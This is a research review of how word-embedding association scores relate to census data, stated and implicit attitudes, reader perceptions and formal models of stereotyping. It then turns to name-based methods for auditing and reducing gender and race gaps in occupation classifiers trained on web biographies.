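Embedding scores could match the census because writers describe the workers they see or the workers they expect. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in an earlier version of the Garg study, circulated under the same title. Crowd workers had rated how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. Taken separately, these ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores, and women's actual share of the jobs (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 41%.

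The team then put the rating and women's actual share of each job into one regression. The rating still predicted the embedding score, but women's share added nothing detectable (*p* > 0.2). Jobs that were closer to the words for women than the employment figures would predict also tended to be rated by crowd workers as more female than the figures would predict, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two discrepancies. The scores therefore seem to follow what people believe about a job more closely than who does it.

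This evidence is good but not conclusive. When a regression includes two related predictors, the one measured with less error has an advantage. The employment figures were for 2015, while the news articles came from earlier years, and census categories don't exactly match everyday job titles. The crowd workers rated the actual job titles, so some of the ratings' advantage may come from this closer match.

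Associations can also come from habits of expression that reflect neither facts nor beliefs. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman of 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. The words "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955. The change mirrored the decline of "social equality" as a euphemism in discussions of racial segregation, rather than a loss of interest in social equality at the newspaper.

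### Attitudes in 39 countries

If text reflects people's beliefs, speakers of languages with stronger associations might also hold stronger stereotypes. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*. They took the results of 657,335 people in 39 countries on an online IAT about gender and careers, adjusted them for age, gender and the order of the rounds, and averaged them by country. They had the career, family and gender words translated and calculated a WEAT-style effect size for each country's main language. First names do not translate, so they used words such as "man" and "woman" instead.

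The average IAT score correlated with the text score at 0.48 for Wikipedia text in 25 languages and at 0.50 for film and television subtitles in 20 languages. With so few languages, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Wikipedia runs from 0.11 to 0.74. The 25 languages are also not independent, since six are Germanic and five are Romance. On the other hand, everyone took the IAT in English, and Lewis and Lupyan expect that this hid some of the differences between languages.

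People had also answered direct questions about how strongly they associated careers and family with men or women. These answers showed no clear relation to the text scores, with correlations of −0.08 for subtitles and 0.34 for Wikipedia. Lewis and Lupyan suggest that the questions may have been too coarse. With 25 languages, the difference between 0.34 and the IAT's 0.48 is too small to mean much, so the Wikipedia results don't show that text matches implicit attitudes better than stated ones. The subtitle results are stronger evidence that it does.

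Lewis and Lupyan also compared the text scores with women's share of science and engineering graduates. Countries with stronger associations in their subtitles tended to have a smaller share of women among these graduates (a correlation of −0.55). They call this compelling evidence that language is related to real-world consequences. For Wikipedia, however, the correlation was only −0.19 and could easily be due to chance.

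A second comparison, between British and American English speakers, avoids many of the differences between countries. It used 31 IATs, with pairs such as rich–beautiful and team–individual. Before analysing the data, the two psychologists registered the prediction that British participants would show an association more strongly than Americans if it was stronger in British text, and vice versa. The data from 27,045 people supported this, but the correlation between the differences in text and the differences in IAT results was only about 0.3.

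None of this shows that language causes the stereotypes. People may write what they already think, or something else may shape both the writing and the attitudes. Lewis and Lupyan tried to narrow down the possibilities by studying features of language that change slowly. Speakers of languages with more gendered job titles, such as "waiter" and "waitress", had stronger career associations on the IAT (a correlation of 0.57), but grammatical gender made no clear difference. They argue that the job-title result would be hard to explain if language merely reflected attitudes. It makes a causal role more plausible, though a society with strict gender roles might also be more likely to develop and keep separate titles.

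Later work complicates the idea that text scores measure how unequal a society is. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* (2023) applied WEAT to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and reported the pattern in its title. Lewis and Lupyan had seen something similar, with a correlation of 0.58 between national income and the career association in text. If the scores simply recorded how far women are shut out of paid work, this would be surprising. (Comparisons between places can also mislead for a more mundane reason: researchers found that the link between text scores and racial attitudes across US regions depended on how often names occurred.)

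A correlation between countries also doesn't have to hold between people. In the IAT data, a country's median age correlated with its average score at 0.64, even after adjusting for participants' own ages. Among individual participants, the correlation between age and score was only 0.06. Knowing only that a person speaks a language with a strong career association would therefore be very little help in predicting that person's attitudes.

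### What readers notice

For a researcher who wants to know whether newspapers portray a group unfairly, it is better to check association scores against what readers notice in the text than against census figures, because scores from unfair coverage ought to differ from the facts. But a word vector depends on an entire collection, and nobody can read all of it. *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a collection of 697,913 German news articles.

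To solve this, they built small sets of sentences that should create a known association. They chose Italians, whom the newspapers portrayed fairly evenly, and two emotions, fear and admiration. Each association needed a pair of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that an Italian actor keeps personal matters private, and the second calls an actor's performance admirable. Neither sentence calls Italians admirable, but the word "actor" connects the two sentences. The team made 347 pairs for each emotion and 347 neutral pairs, then edited them so they would make sense to readers.

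Next, they removed every mention of Italians from the news collection, inserted one set of sentences and trained new GloVe vectors. They did this 100 times for each set, because vectors for a word with only about 300 mentions vary between training runs. The score, which had the same form as WEFAT, leaned on average towards fear for the fear sentences and towards admiration for the admiration sentences. The neutral sentences scored in between, but closer to admiration.

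Finally, 1,937 German-speaking volunteers each read 50 sentences from one of the sets and rated how the sentences portrayed Italians. Those who read the fear sentences found the portrayal more negative and more fearful than the others, and those who read the admiration sentences found it the most positive. The set people read explained 20% of the variation in their ratings of positivity, 21% in admiration and 16% in fear, which are large effects for a survey experiment. Contrary to one prediction, readers of the admiration sentences perceived no less fear than readers of the neutral ones. This is a problem for the score, which treats fear and admiration as opposite ends of one scale.

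The experiment is the most direct evidence that people can perceive what the score measures, but its conditions were favourable. Müller and colleagues used word vectors to find the connecting words, and the volunteers read in one sitting sentences that would normally be scattered across thousands of articles. There were too few fear sentences about Italians, so the team took sentences about Spaniards and changed the nationality. The volunteers were unusually well educated, and the test covered one group with no strong stereotype in either direction. Müller and colleagues also note that they compared only three levels of association, so it is unknown whether readers would perceive an association with twice the score as twice as strong.

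The fear sentences also show that an association may have little to do with a group's character. In one, an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation, and the paired sentence says a mayor fears an escalation of violence. The link to fear comes from the kind of event the newspapers were covering, not from any description of the Italian as frightening.

### Judges' votes and workers' pay

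Judges are unusual because they write a great deal and also make decisions that researchers can count. In *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (2024), Ash, Chen and Ornaghi used word vectors to measure how strongly the opinions of individual US appeals court judges associated men with careers and women with family. Judges with stronger associations voted more conservatively in cases on gender issues. They were also more likely to reverse a lower-court decision if a woman had made it and less likely to assign a female colleague to write an opinion, and they cited fewer opinions by women. Cases reach these judges more or less at random, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain the pattern.

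This result is closer to a decision than any of the other comparisons, but it is about people. The judge's attitude presumably influences both the writing and the votes, and editing the opinions afterwards would not change how the judge voted. Software that uses word vectors has no such attitude influencing its decisions.

With pay, the expected link between language and inequality turned out to run the other way. Minot, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *The Resume Paradox*, drew on a database of more than 200 million American résumés. For each occupation, they measured how differently men and women described their work, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

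$$\tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of word *i* in women's and men's résumés. The result is zero if men and women use every word equally often, and it grows as their vocabularies diverge. It requires only word counts, not word vectors or a list of gendered words.

Women's pay was closer to men's in occupations where their résumés differed more from men's (a correlation of 0.34), the opposite of what the team expected. After they controlled for year, location and type of occupation, a doubling of this difference between résumés went with a 5.1% rise in women's pay as a share of men's, or about $2,797 a year for the average woman.

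Minot and colleagues also added a WEAT-style score for the gender associations of the words in the résumés. By itself, the score explained about 6% of the variation in relative pay, but it added nothing once the other variables were in the model. It better predicted the balance of men and women in an occupation, explaining about 18% of the variation by itself and still contributing in the full model. This agrees with the WEFAT result for job titles. People know and write about who holds a job, but few know how men's and women's pay differs within it.

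The data can't show why different language goes with more equal pay. The résumés were not a representative sample, and the database inferred each worker's gender, but the team could not check how accurately. They tentatively attribute the pattern to specialisation. Women lawyers' résumés contained more words such as "guardianship" and "domestic", and men's contained more such as "accident" and "intellectual", which suggests that they practised different kinds of law. Those specialities may pay differently, but the difference would not depend on whether "guardianship" is closer to "she" or to "he" in a word embedding.

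## How can a stereotype be written into a model of fairness?

Some models of fairness treat a stereotype as a number that distorts how an evaluator or a data set represents the members of a group. These models specify how a stereotype changes one applicant's record, whereas census figures, surveys and votes only connect association scores with facts and beliefs about groups. If researchers could estimate that number from text, they could use association scores to predict decisions.

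### Pulling a group towards one member

Psychologists use the word "exemplar" for a particular person who comes to mind as typical of a group. Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, gave this idea a geometric form. Each person is a point whose coordinates are features such as test scores. Stereotyping moves every member of one group part of the way towards the exemplar:

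$$p'=(1-a)\,p+a\,c$$

Here *p* is the person's true position, *c* is the exemplar's position and *a* is the strength of the stereotype. At *a* = 0 nothing changes, and at *a* = 1 everyone in the group looks identical to the exemplar. The positions of the other group's members do not change. The formula can also apply to only some features so that, for example, Asian applicants look more alike than they are in mathematics but not in sport.

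Suppose three members of a group have aptitudes of 40, 60 and 80, and the exemplar is the person with 40. With *a* = 0.5, their recorded scores are 40, 50 and 60. The average falls from 60 to 50 and the range halves. The person with an aptitude of 80 now fails a cut-off of 70, while someone in the other group with the same aptitude still passes.

Abbasi and colleagues tried this on invented data. In the regression experiment, 2,000 people each had a randomly assigned group and three random features between 0 and 1. The outcome to be predicted was −x₃ + 2x₄ plus a little noise, with higher values being better. The exemplar was the person with the lowest outcome. As *a* increased, the average prediction for the stereotyped group fell linearly.

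This follows from the set-up, because the average outcome without stereotyping is 0.5 and the exemplar's is close to −1, so the group's average has to be about 0.5 − 1.5*a*. An exemplar with a high outcome would have raised it. Abbasi and colleagues also recalculated the outcomes from the distorted features, which left the regression coefficients almost unchanged. The problem is harder when the outcomes are right and only the features are distorted, as when an employer records job performance accurately but aptitude badly. They derive a formula for how the coefficients would change in that case, but their experiment doesn't test it.

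For clustering, they generated two clouds of points, each with equal shares of both social groups, and used k-means, a standard method that sorts points around a chosen number of centres. Without stereotyping, k-means should find the two clouds. As *a* increased, the clusters matched the original clouds less well and separated the social groups more. An existing "fair clustering" method kept the groups balanced but left points further from their centres.

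### Undoing the pull

Reversing the formula requires *a* and *c*, and neither is in the data. Abbasi and colleagues therefore assume that the two groups have essentially the same distribution before any distortion, which is known as the "We're All Equal" assumption. The other group's average can then stand in for the stereotyped group's true average.

In the example, the stereotyped group's recorded average is 50. If the other group's average is 60 and the exemplar is the person with 40, then 50 = (1 − *a*) × 60 + *a* × 40, which gives *a* = 0.5. Reversing the pull toward the exemplar turns the recorded values 40, 50 and 60 back into 40, 60 and 80. In the full procedure, the true averages may differ slightly. The program tries each member of the group as a possible exemplar and chooses the one that requires the smallest *a*.

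The correction largely removed the effects in both experiments. But the team had drawn both groups from the same distributions, so the assumption was true by design. Scores alone can't show whether stereotyping occurred. If the three people's real aptitudes had been 40, 50 and 60, with no stereotyping, the scores would have been the same and the correction would still have raised them to 40, 60 and 80.

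Abbasi and colleagues accept that the assumption sometimes fails, for example because women are on average shorter than men. They also note that nobody has validated their exemplar model on people, and that a real stereotype might affect some members of a group, such as celebrities, less than others.

### Exaggerating a real difference

The second model starts from groups that do differ. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built it on an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that people judge a group by what distinguishes it. The representativeness of a trait *t* for a group G, compared with another group −G, is

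$$R(t)=\frac{P(t\mid G)}{P(t\mid -G)}$$

A trait can be highly representative of a group and still rare in it. People think of Floridians as elderly because Florida differs most from the rest of the country in its share of people over 65, but only about 17% of Floridians are that old. Which traits are representative also depends on the comparison group. Red hair distinguishes the Irish from other Europeans, but when they are compared with the Scots, a more likely stereotype of the Irish is that they are Catholic.

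In the model, people overweight representative traits when they estimate how common each trait is. One version of the formula multiplies each true share by its representativeness raised to a power ρ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P^{\text{st}}(t\mid G)=\frac{P(t\mid G)\,R(t)^{\rho}}{\sum_s P(s\mid G)\,R(s)^{\rho}}$$

An exponent of zero gives accurate beliefs. Suppose that 2% of women and 6% of men are engineers, and that the exponent ρ is 2. For women, being an engineer has a representativeness of 2/6, and not being one has a representativeness of 98/94. The two weighted shares are 0.02 × (2/6)² = 0.0022 and 0.98 × (98/94)² = 1.065. Dividing the first by their sum gives a perceived share of about 0.2%. The same calculation for men gives 38%. Men are three times as likely as women to be engineers, but are perceived to be about 185 times as likely. The belief about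 men is wrong by about 32 percentage points, and the belief about women by about 2.

If 4% of each group were engineers, the ratio would be 1 and no exponent could change the belief. Bordalo and colleagues call this the "kernel of truth", meaning that a stereotype can only exaggerate a difference that already exists. The model therefore excludes stereotypes that began as propaganda, and they acknowledge that it doesn't cover every feature of stereotyping.

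They first tested the idea with cartoon figures in coloured T-shirts. Participants saw 25 girls, 13 in purple and 12 in green, beside 25 boys. When the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers, 35% of participants wrongly picked the less common colour as the most common. When the boys' green shirts were changed to blue, so that only girls wore green and only boys wore blue, 46% made this mistake, although the girls' shirts were the same as before. Across all the experiments of this type, the effects were in the predicted direction in eight of eleven samples.

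The second test used surveys of Americans' political views and of what they thought the other side believed. For 109 of 111 combinations of issue and year, people thought liberals and conservatives were further apart than they were. Bordalo and colleagues derived a simplified version of the model for this:

$$\text{believed average of }G=(1+\gamma)\times\text{true average of }G-\gamma\times\text{true average of }{-G}$$

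If γ is positive, beliefs about conservatives depend on what liberals think. The estimated coefficients mostly had the predicted signs, but their sizes fit less well. The equation implies a coefficient above 1 for a group's own average, while the estimates in the six regressions ranged from 0.39 to 1.02. The data support the idea that people exaggerate real differences between groups more than they support this exact formula.

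Abbasi and colleagues used the exponent version to distort the training data of a naive Bayes classifier. For each possible label, this kind of classifier multiplies the probabilities of the recorded features given that label, as if the features were independent, and then picks the label with the highest result. Each invented applicant was either Asian or not, and either good at mathematics or not, and the label was whether an employer selected them for interview. As the exponent rose from 1 to 10, the classifier selected more of the Asian applicants while its decisions about everyone else stayed the same, which shows that a flattering stereotype can also create a decision gap.

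The proposed correction again assumes that the groups are nearly alike, which would be wrong for the engineers. The printed procedure also appears to use the wrong exponent. In this version only one group's shares are distorted, so the distorted ratio is proportional to the true ratio raised to the power 1 + ρ. Undoing the distortion requires the exponent 1/(1 + ρ), but the procedure uses 1/ρ. With ρ known to be 2, the cube root recovers the 2% of women engineers, but the square root gives 1.1%.

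### Dividing merit by a bias factor

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models the distortion as an error in the evaluator's judgment. A committee chooses finalists for a job, and each applicant has a "potential", a number for future performance. The committee sees the majority applicants' potential correctly but divides the potential of every applicant from the other group by a bias factor β greater than 1. With β = 1.25, an applicant from that group with a potential of 10 is rated 8 and ranks below a majority applicant with a potential of 9.

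They used the model to study the Rooney Rule, named after a 2002 policy of America's National Football League, which requires at least one finalist from the disadvantaged group. Does the rule raise or lower the finalists' total potential? Potentials in both groups follow the same power law, in which a few people far exceed the rest:

$$P(\text{potential}\ge t)=t^{-(1+\delta)}$$

With two finalists, δ = 1 and many applicants in equal numbers from each group, their formula implies that the rule helps once β exceeds about 1.85. Below that, a disadvantaged applicant who misses the shortlist is on average weaker than the finalist she would replace. If there are only three disadvantaged applicants for every ten others, β has to exceed about 9. If there are fewer than one for every four, the rule lowers the total however biased the committee is. A modest error in β can therefore reverse the advice.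 (The calculation leaves out other reasons for wanting a diverse shortlist, as Kleinberg and Raghavan stress.)

They also show how to estimate β from past hiring rather than from text. If a firm makes one offer a year and *r* is the number of disadvantaged applicants per majority applicant, the odds that the offer goes to a disadvantaged applicant are about $r\beta^{-(1+\delta)}$. If the groups have equal numbers of applicants and δ is 1, a group that receives 20% of the offers has odds of 0.25, so β is 2. If δ is 0.5, the same record gives a β of about 2.5. The estimate also depends on the two groups having the same distribution of potential, because any real difference in qualifications would count as bias. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, a 2022 paper, extends the analysis from one affected group to people who belong to several.

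The models differ on what an undistorted record would look like. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the groups are equal, and the correction for the exemplar model rests on the same assumption. In Bordalo and colleagues' model, stereotypes exaggerate a real difference between groups. If 0.2% of women in a data set are engineers, the corrected figure might therefore be 2% or about 6%, depending on the model.

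### Getting the number from text

Representativeness is the easiest of these quantities to connect with text, because it is a ratio of probabilities and word counts can provide one. The link is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. For a trait word *t* and the words for a group G,

$$\operatorname{PMI}(t,G)=\log\frac{P(t,G)}{P(t)\,P(G)}=\log\frac{P(t\mid G)}{P(t)}$$

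Subtracting the PMI for the comparison group cancels P(*t*), the overall frequency of the trait word:

$$\operatorname{PMI}(t,G)-\operatorname{PMI}(t,-G)=\log\frac{P(t\mid G)}{P(t\mid -G)}=\log R(t)$$

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed this difference as a measure of bias. They counted words that occurred within ten words of each other in English Wikipedia, using the gender terms from the WEAT studies. For "nurse" the difference was 1.316, so the word is e^1.316 = 3.73 times as likely to occur near the female terms as near the male ones, allowing for how often each set occurs.

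Counting also gives a margin of error, which depends mainly on how often the rarer pairing occurs. If "nurse" occurred 100 times near female terms and 50 times near male ones, the 95% interval would run from the ratio divided by about 1.4 to the ratio multiplied by about 1.4. Across occupations, the count-based measure correlated with women's share of the jobs almost as strongly (0.69) as word2vec and GloVe vectors trained on the same text (0.71). Giving more weight to the more precise estimates raised the count-based measure's correlation to 0.79.

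PMI only registers words that occur near each other, so rare words give unreliable counts and synonyms have to be listed by hand. Embeddings partly avoid these problems. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, used PMI alongside WEAT on historical newspapers, where scanning errors also garble some words.

### Why the step is unsafe

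The algebra is exact, but P(*t* | G) in the text is the chance that "nurse" turns up near a word such as "she", while the model needs the chance that a woman is a nurse. If nine nurses in ten are women and there are as many women as men, a woman is nine times as likely as a man to be a nurse. The ratio in Wikipedia's text, 3.73, is less than half of that. A text ratio can be higher or lower than the population ratio because a biography may mention "he" fifty times and the man's job once, famous people get far more text than ordinary ones, and writers often leave out what readers expect.

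The ratio measured in text may already include the exaggeration. Suppose the writers of a collection describe men accurately but exaggerate about women with an exponent of 2, so that they believe and write as if 0.2% of women are engineers. The text ratio would be about 1 to 29 instead of the true 1 to 3. A modeller who mistook the text ratio for the true one and applied the exponent again would predict a perceived share of about two women in a million.

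Language models, which learn from such text, give some evidence of how large this problem might be. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% when language models play the respondents. Other gaps shrink or reverse. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that Black adults' mental health symptoms are 0.33 points more severe than White adults' in the US population but 0.13 points less severe in the simulations, though the simulated gap is too small to distinguish from zero. A single positive exponent cannot both exaggerate the first difference and shrink or reverse the second.

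Sometimes there is hardly any real difference for a stereotype to exaggerate. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) asked people what they saw in abstract art and inkblots, and what members of various groups would see. A classifier that tried to tell the groups apart from people's own answers was right 46–60% of the time, little better than a coin toss. It was right 57–79% of the time using people's guesses about the groups, and 71–99.9% of the time using guesses from two small language models released in 2024. The differences in the models' guesses did not correspond to those in people's own answers. If this is common, it undermines the assumption that mach ​ines' stereotypes contain a kernel of truth, though the study covers only two models, both now old.

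WEAT's *d* is even less suitable as an input to the models. It is neither a probability nor a bias factor, which has no upper limit and acts on one person's merit. The career test's *d* of 1.81 happens to be just below the 1.85 at which the Rooney Rule starts to help in the example above, but that has no bearing on whether an employer should adopt the rule. The names tests also provide no way to convert closeness to pleasant words into a discount on ability.

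A search found no studies that estimate *a*, ρ or β from a collection of text. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) came closest. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, they estimated γ, the exaggeration in the political surveys, from language models' answers. They asked six models where the Republican and Democratic parties stood on various issues and compared the answers with the views of the parties' supporters. On one survey, the models' average γ ranged from 0.59 to 1.66, compared with 0.44 for human respondents. If Republicans averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats 3.5, people would place Republicans at about 4.9, and the models that exaggerated most would place them at about 6.2.

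The standard deviation across questions was larger than the average for three of these six models and for the human respondents. On a second questionnaire, about moral values, one model's γ was negative, meaning that the model understated the differences. An exponent estimated on one topic is therefore unlikely to apply to another.

A proper fit from text would need, for many traits, the true share of each group with the trait, the share people believe has it, and the text ratio. The 2017 comparison by Garg and colleagues came close, but their crowd workers rated how stereotypically male or female a job seemed instead of estimating a percentage. With estimated percentages, researchers could calculate the exponent in people's beliefs and check whether the text ratio follows the beliefs or the facts.

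## How are learned associations used to label groups and score a classifier?

Besides supplying numbers for formal models of distortion, word vectors can be used more directly to check classifiers, programs that sort people or texts into categories, for bias. A company that wants to check its software often has no record of people's race or gender, but it usually has their names, and the vectors of names contain information about both. Word vectors can also show how typical a person's writing is of their gender, or how closely a group's name is associated with words for warmth and ability. Researchers have compared all three with the mistakes classifiers make.

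### A collection of biographies

Much of the research on occupations uses the dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built for *Bias in Bios* from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median biography has 72 words. A classifier has to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence. People usually write biographies in the third person, so the pronouns reveal the subject's gender unless the subject uses neither "he" nor "she". The biographies do not record race.

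The team's simplest classifier, which registers only the words that occur, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would start with a pool more male than the profession. Across the 28 occupations, the classifier tended to miss whichever gender was rarer, and the gap in true positive rate (women's minus men's) correlated with women's share of the job at 0.85.

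Names and pronouns caused part of this. When the team removed first names and swapped "he" with "she", the simple classifier's answer changed for 5.5% of the biographies, and the answer of a classifier that used the average of each biography's word vectors changed for 12.2%. But deleting names and pronouns only lowered the simple classifier's correlation from 0.85 to 0.74. The remaining text included words that indicated gender, such as "women", "husband" and "mother", and other programs correctly predicted the subject's gender from it 66–68% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of men and women.

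De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained a neural network on biographies without pronouns and then tested it on biographies that had them. Although "she" never appeared in the training data, the network gave the word much more "attention" weight than a network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word embeddings that the network started from. Presumably it had learned to use words like "women", whose vectors are close to the one for "she". Attention weights are an imperfect guide to what changes a network's answer, but the result suggests how an association in the vectors can get into a classifier even after someone has removed the pronouns from its training data.

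### Names in place of group labels

Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, used the associations in names to narrow the gaps between groups without knowing anyone's group. Employers often lack this information, and the law may restrict its use. The method also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which groups to protect.

Each person *i* gets a name vector, the average of the vectors *E* for their first and last names:

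$$n_i=\tfrac12\big(E[\text{first}_i]+E[\text{last}_i]\big)$$

A classifier learns by adjusting its weights to make a "loss" as small as possible, where the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Romanov and colleagues add a penalty that grows when the classifier is more confident about people with some kinds of names than with others:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\,L_{\text{names}}$$

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier doesn't take names as input, so it doesn't need them after training. This helps people such as a woman called Alex, whose gender a program could easily guess wrong if it had to infer it from her name when making the decision.

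They tried two penalties. One uses k-means to sort the name vectors into *k* clusters. For each occupation *c*, it then compares every pair of clusters *u* and *v*:

$$l_c=\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{u,v}\big(\bar p_{c,u}-\bar p_{c,v}\big)^2$$

$\bar p_{c,u}$ is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct answer for people in occupation *c* whose names are in cluster *u*. When the names in the biographies were split into 12 clusters, one had mostly Asian names, one had mostly white men's names and two had mostly women's names. Several others were mixed.

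The other penalty uses the covariance between the name vectors and the same probabilities:

$$l_c=\operatorname*{mean}_{i\text{ in }c}\big[(p_i-\bar p_c)(n_i-\bar n_c)\big]$$

This gives one covariance for each number in the name vector. These covariances form a vector, and the penalty is the length of that vector, averaged over occupations.

Suppose four surgeons have name vectors with only one number each, −1 for Mary and Anna and +1 for John and Paul. The classifier gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.4 for Mary, 0.5 for Anna, 0.7 for John and 0.8 for Paul. The mean probability is 0.6. Multiplying each person's difference from the mean by their name number gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average of these products is the covariance, 0.15. If the women and men are in separate clusters, the cluster averages are 0.45 and 0.75, and the cluster penalty is the squared difference between them,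 0.30² = 0.09.

The covariance measures only linear relationships. If three people have names at −1, 0 and +1 and probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, the covariance is zero, although the person in the middle does much worse. Comparing clusters could reveal this, but not differences within a cluster. If the clusters separate names only by gender, the method doesn't penalise a gap between races.

### What the penalties achieved

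Romanov and colleagues tested both on the biographies and on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined the gaps for the different occupations (or income classes) into one number by taking the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight. The balanced true positive rate is the average over the classes, so a large class counts no more than a small one. These are the results with λ = 2:

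| Data | Penalty | Balanced true positive rate | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 0.795 | 0.299 | 0.120 |
| Adult | Clusters | 0.793 | 0.259 | 0.085 |
| Adult | Covariance | 0.790 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| Biographies | None | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.051 |
| Biographies | Clusters | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.047 |
| Biographies | Covariance | 0.779 | 0.169 | 0.048 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | None | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
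| Biographies without names and pronouns | Clusters | 0.778 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns | Covariance | 0.775 | 0.108 | 0.046 |

On the Adult data, the covariance penalty cut the gender gap by almost half and the race gap by a third, while lowering the true positive rate by half a percentage point. With λ = 6, the gaps fell to 0.046 and 0.038, but the true positive rate fell by about 7%. Closing the gender gap completely would have lowered the rate to 50%, no better than guessing between the two income classes.

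The design of the Adult test strongly favoured the method, however. The records have no names, so Romanov and colleagues sorted real first names into four lists by race and gender and gave each person a name from the matching list. Nobody therefore had a name typical of another group. The classifier also received race and gender as inputs, and the penalty moved the weights on those inputs towards zero. Deleting the two inputs might have had much the same effect, but they did not report that comparison. They also noticed that the weight on age shrank and suggested that the penalty may have reduced some age bias. But they had assigned the names using only race and gender, so the names held no information about age beyond what race and gender gave.

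The penalties had a much smaller effect on the biographies, where the names are real. At best, they reduced the gender gap from 0.173 to 0.165. Deleting names and pronouns lowered it to 0.111, almost eight times as large a reduction, with less loss of accuracy. Once these were deleted, the penalties made hardly any difference. Part of the problem was overfitting, because the classifier had more than 11,000 weights for each occupation. With the cluster penalty at λ = 2, the gender gap was only 0.05 on the training data, but most of that improvement did not carry over to new biographies.

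### When a proxy label is wrong

The race gaps for the biographies need particular care because Romanov and colleagues had to infer race from names. They looked up whether most people with each first name, and most people with each surname, were white. If the two disagreed, their procedure in effect picked one at random. They acknowledge in a footnote that such inference can be inaccurate and reductive. The small improvement from 0.051 to 0.047 is therefore evidence about people with typically white names and people with other names, and only indirectly about race.

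Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of white and 60% of non-white professionals, a true gap of 20 points. If 10% of those labelled white are not white, that group's measured rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78%. If 30% of those labelled non-white are in fact white, the other measured rate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66%. The measured gap is only 12 points. In general, if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two shares of wrong labels,

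$$\text{measured gap}=(1-e_1-e_2)\times\text{true gap}$$

This assumes that the classifier does as well on mislabelled people as on everyone else in their true group. That may be false, because someone's name can be related to the rest of their biography. Suppose that half of the non-white professionals have typically white names, and that the classifier recognises 80% of that half but only 60% of the other. The true rate for non-white professionals is then 70%, 10 points below the white rate of 80%. An auditor who labelled people by name would compare 80% with 60% and measure a gap of 20 points.

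In training, a poor proxy mostly weakens the penalty. The risk is greater in an audit, because wrong labels can shrink the measured gap, and a company might take the smaller gap as evidence that its software is fair. Names that rarely occur in text add to the problem because their vectors are less reliable.

### Women who fit the norm and women who don't

Unequal treatment within a group can go unnoticed even when the group labels are accurate. A classifier might recognise men and women surgeons at the same rate, but the women it recognises might mainly be those whose biographies resemble men's. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norm Bias*, devised a way to look for this and tried it on the biographies.

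They first trained a program, the "norm scorer", to tell "she" biographies from "he" biographies after removing names, titles and pronouns. Its input is the average of a biography's word vectors. They weighted the training data so that women and men counted equally within every occupation, which prevents the scorer from simply learning that nurses are usually women. The scorer was right 68% of the time. Its output *G*(*x*) is the estimated probability that biography *x* is about a woman, and they treat it as a measure of how closely the biography follows feminine norms.

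For each occupation *c*, they took only the women and calculated

$$r_c=\text{rank correlation between } G(x) \text{ and } \hat Y_c(x)$$

where $\hat Y_c(x)$ is the probability that the occupation classifier gives to the woman's true occupation. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. Suppose four women surgeons have norm scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the classifier's probabilities for "surgeon" are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The correlation is −0.8, so the classifier is generally more confident about the women whose biographies read more like men's.

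Finally, they calculated a second rank correlation, between $r_c$ and women's share of each occupation, over all 28 occupations. A high value of this "norm correlation" means the classifier favours masculine writing in mostly male jobs relative to mostly female ones.

One common way to enforce equal true positive rates is to give each group its own cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 0.6 recognises one of the four women. If the classifier recognises half of the men, lowering the women's cut-off to 0.45 closes the gap. But the women's order has not changed, so the correlation is still −0.8. The same happened in the real data:

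| Text model | Fairness method | Gender gap | Norm correlation | Norm correlation without job-related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word counts | Covariance penalty on names | 0.074 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Word counts | Adversarial training | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Averaged word vectors | Separate cut-offs | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
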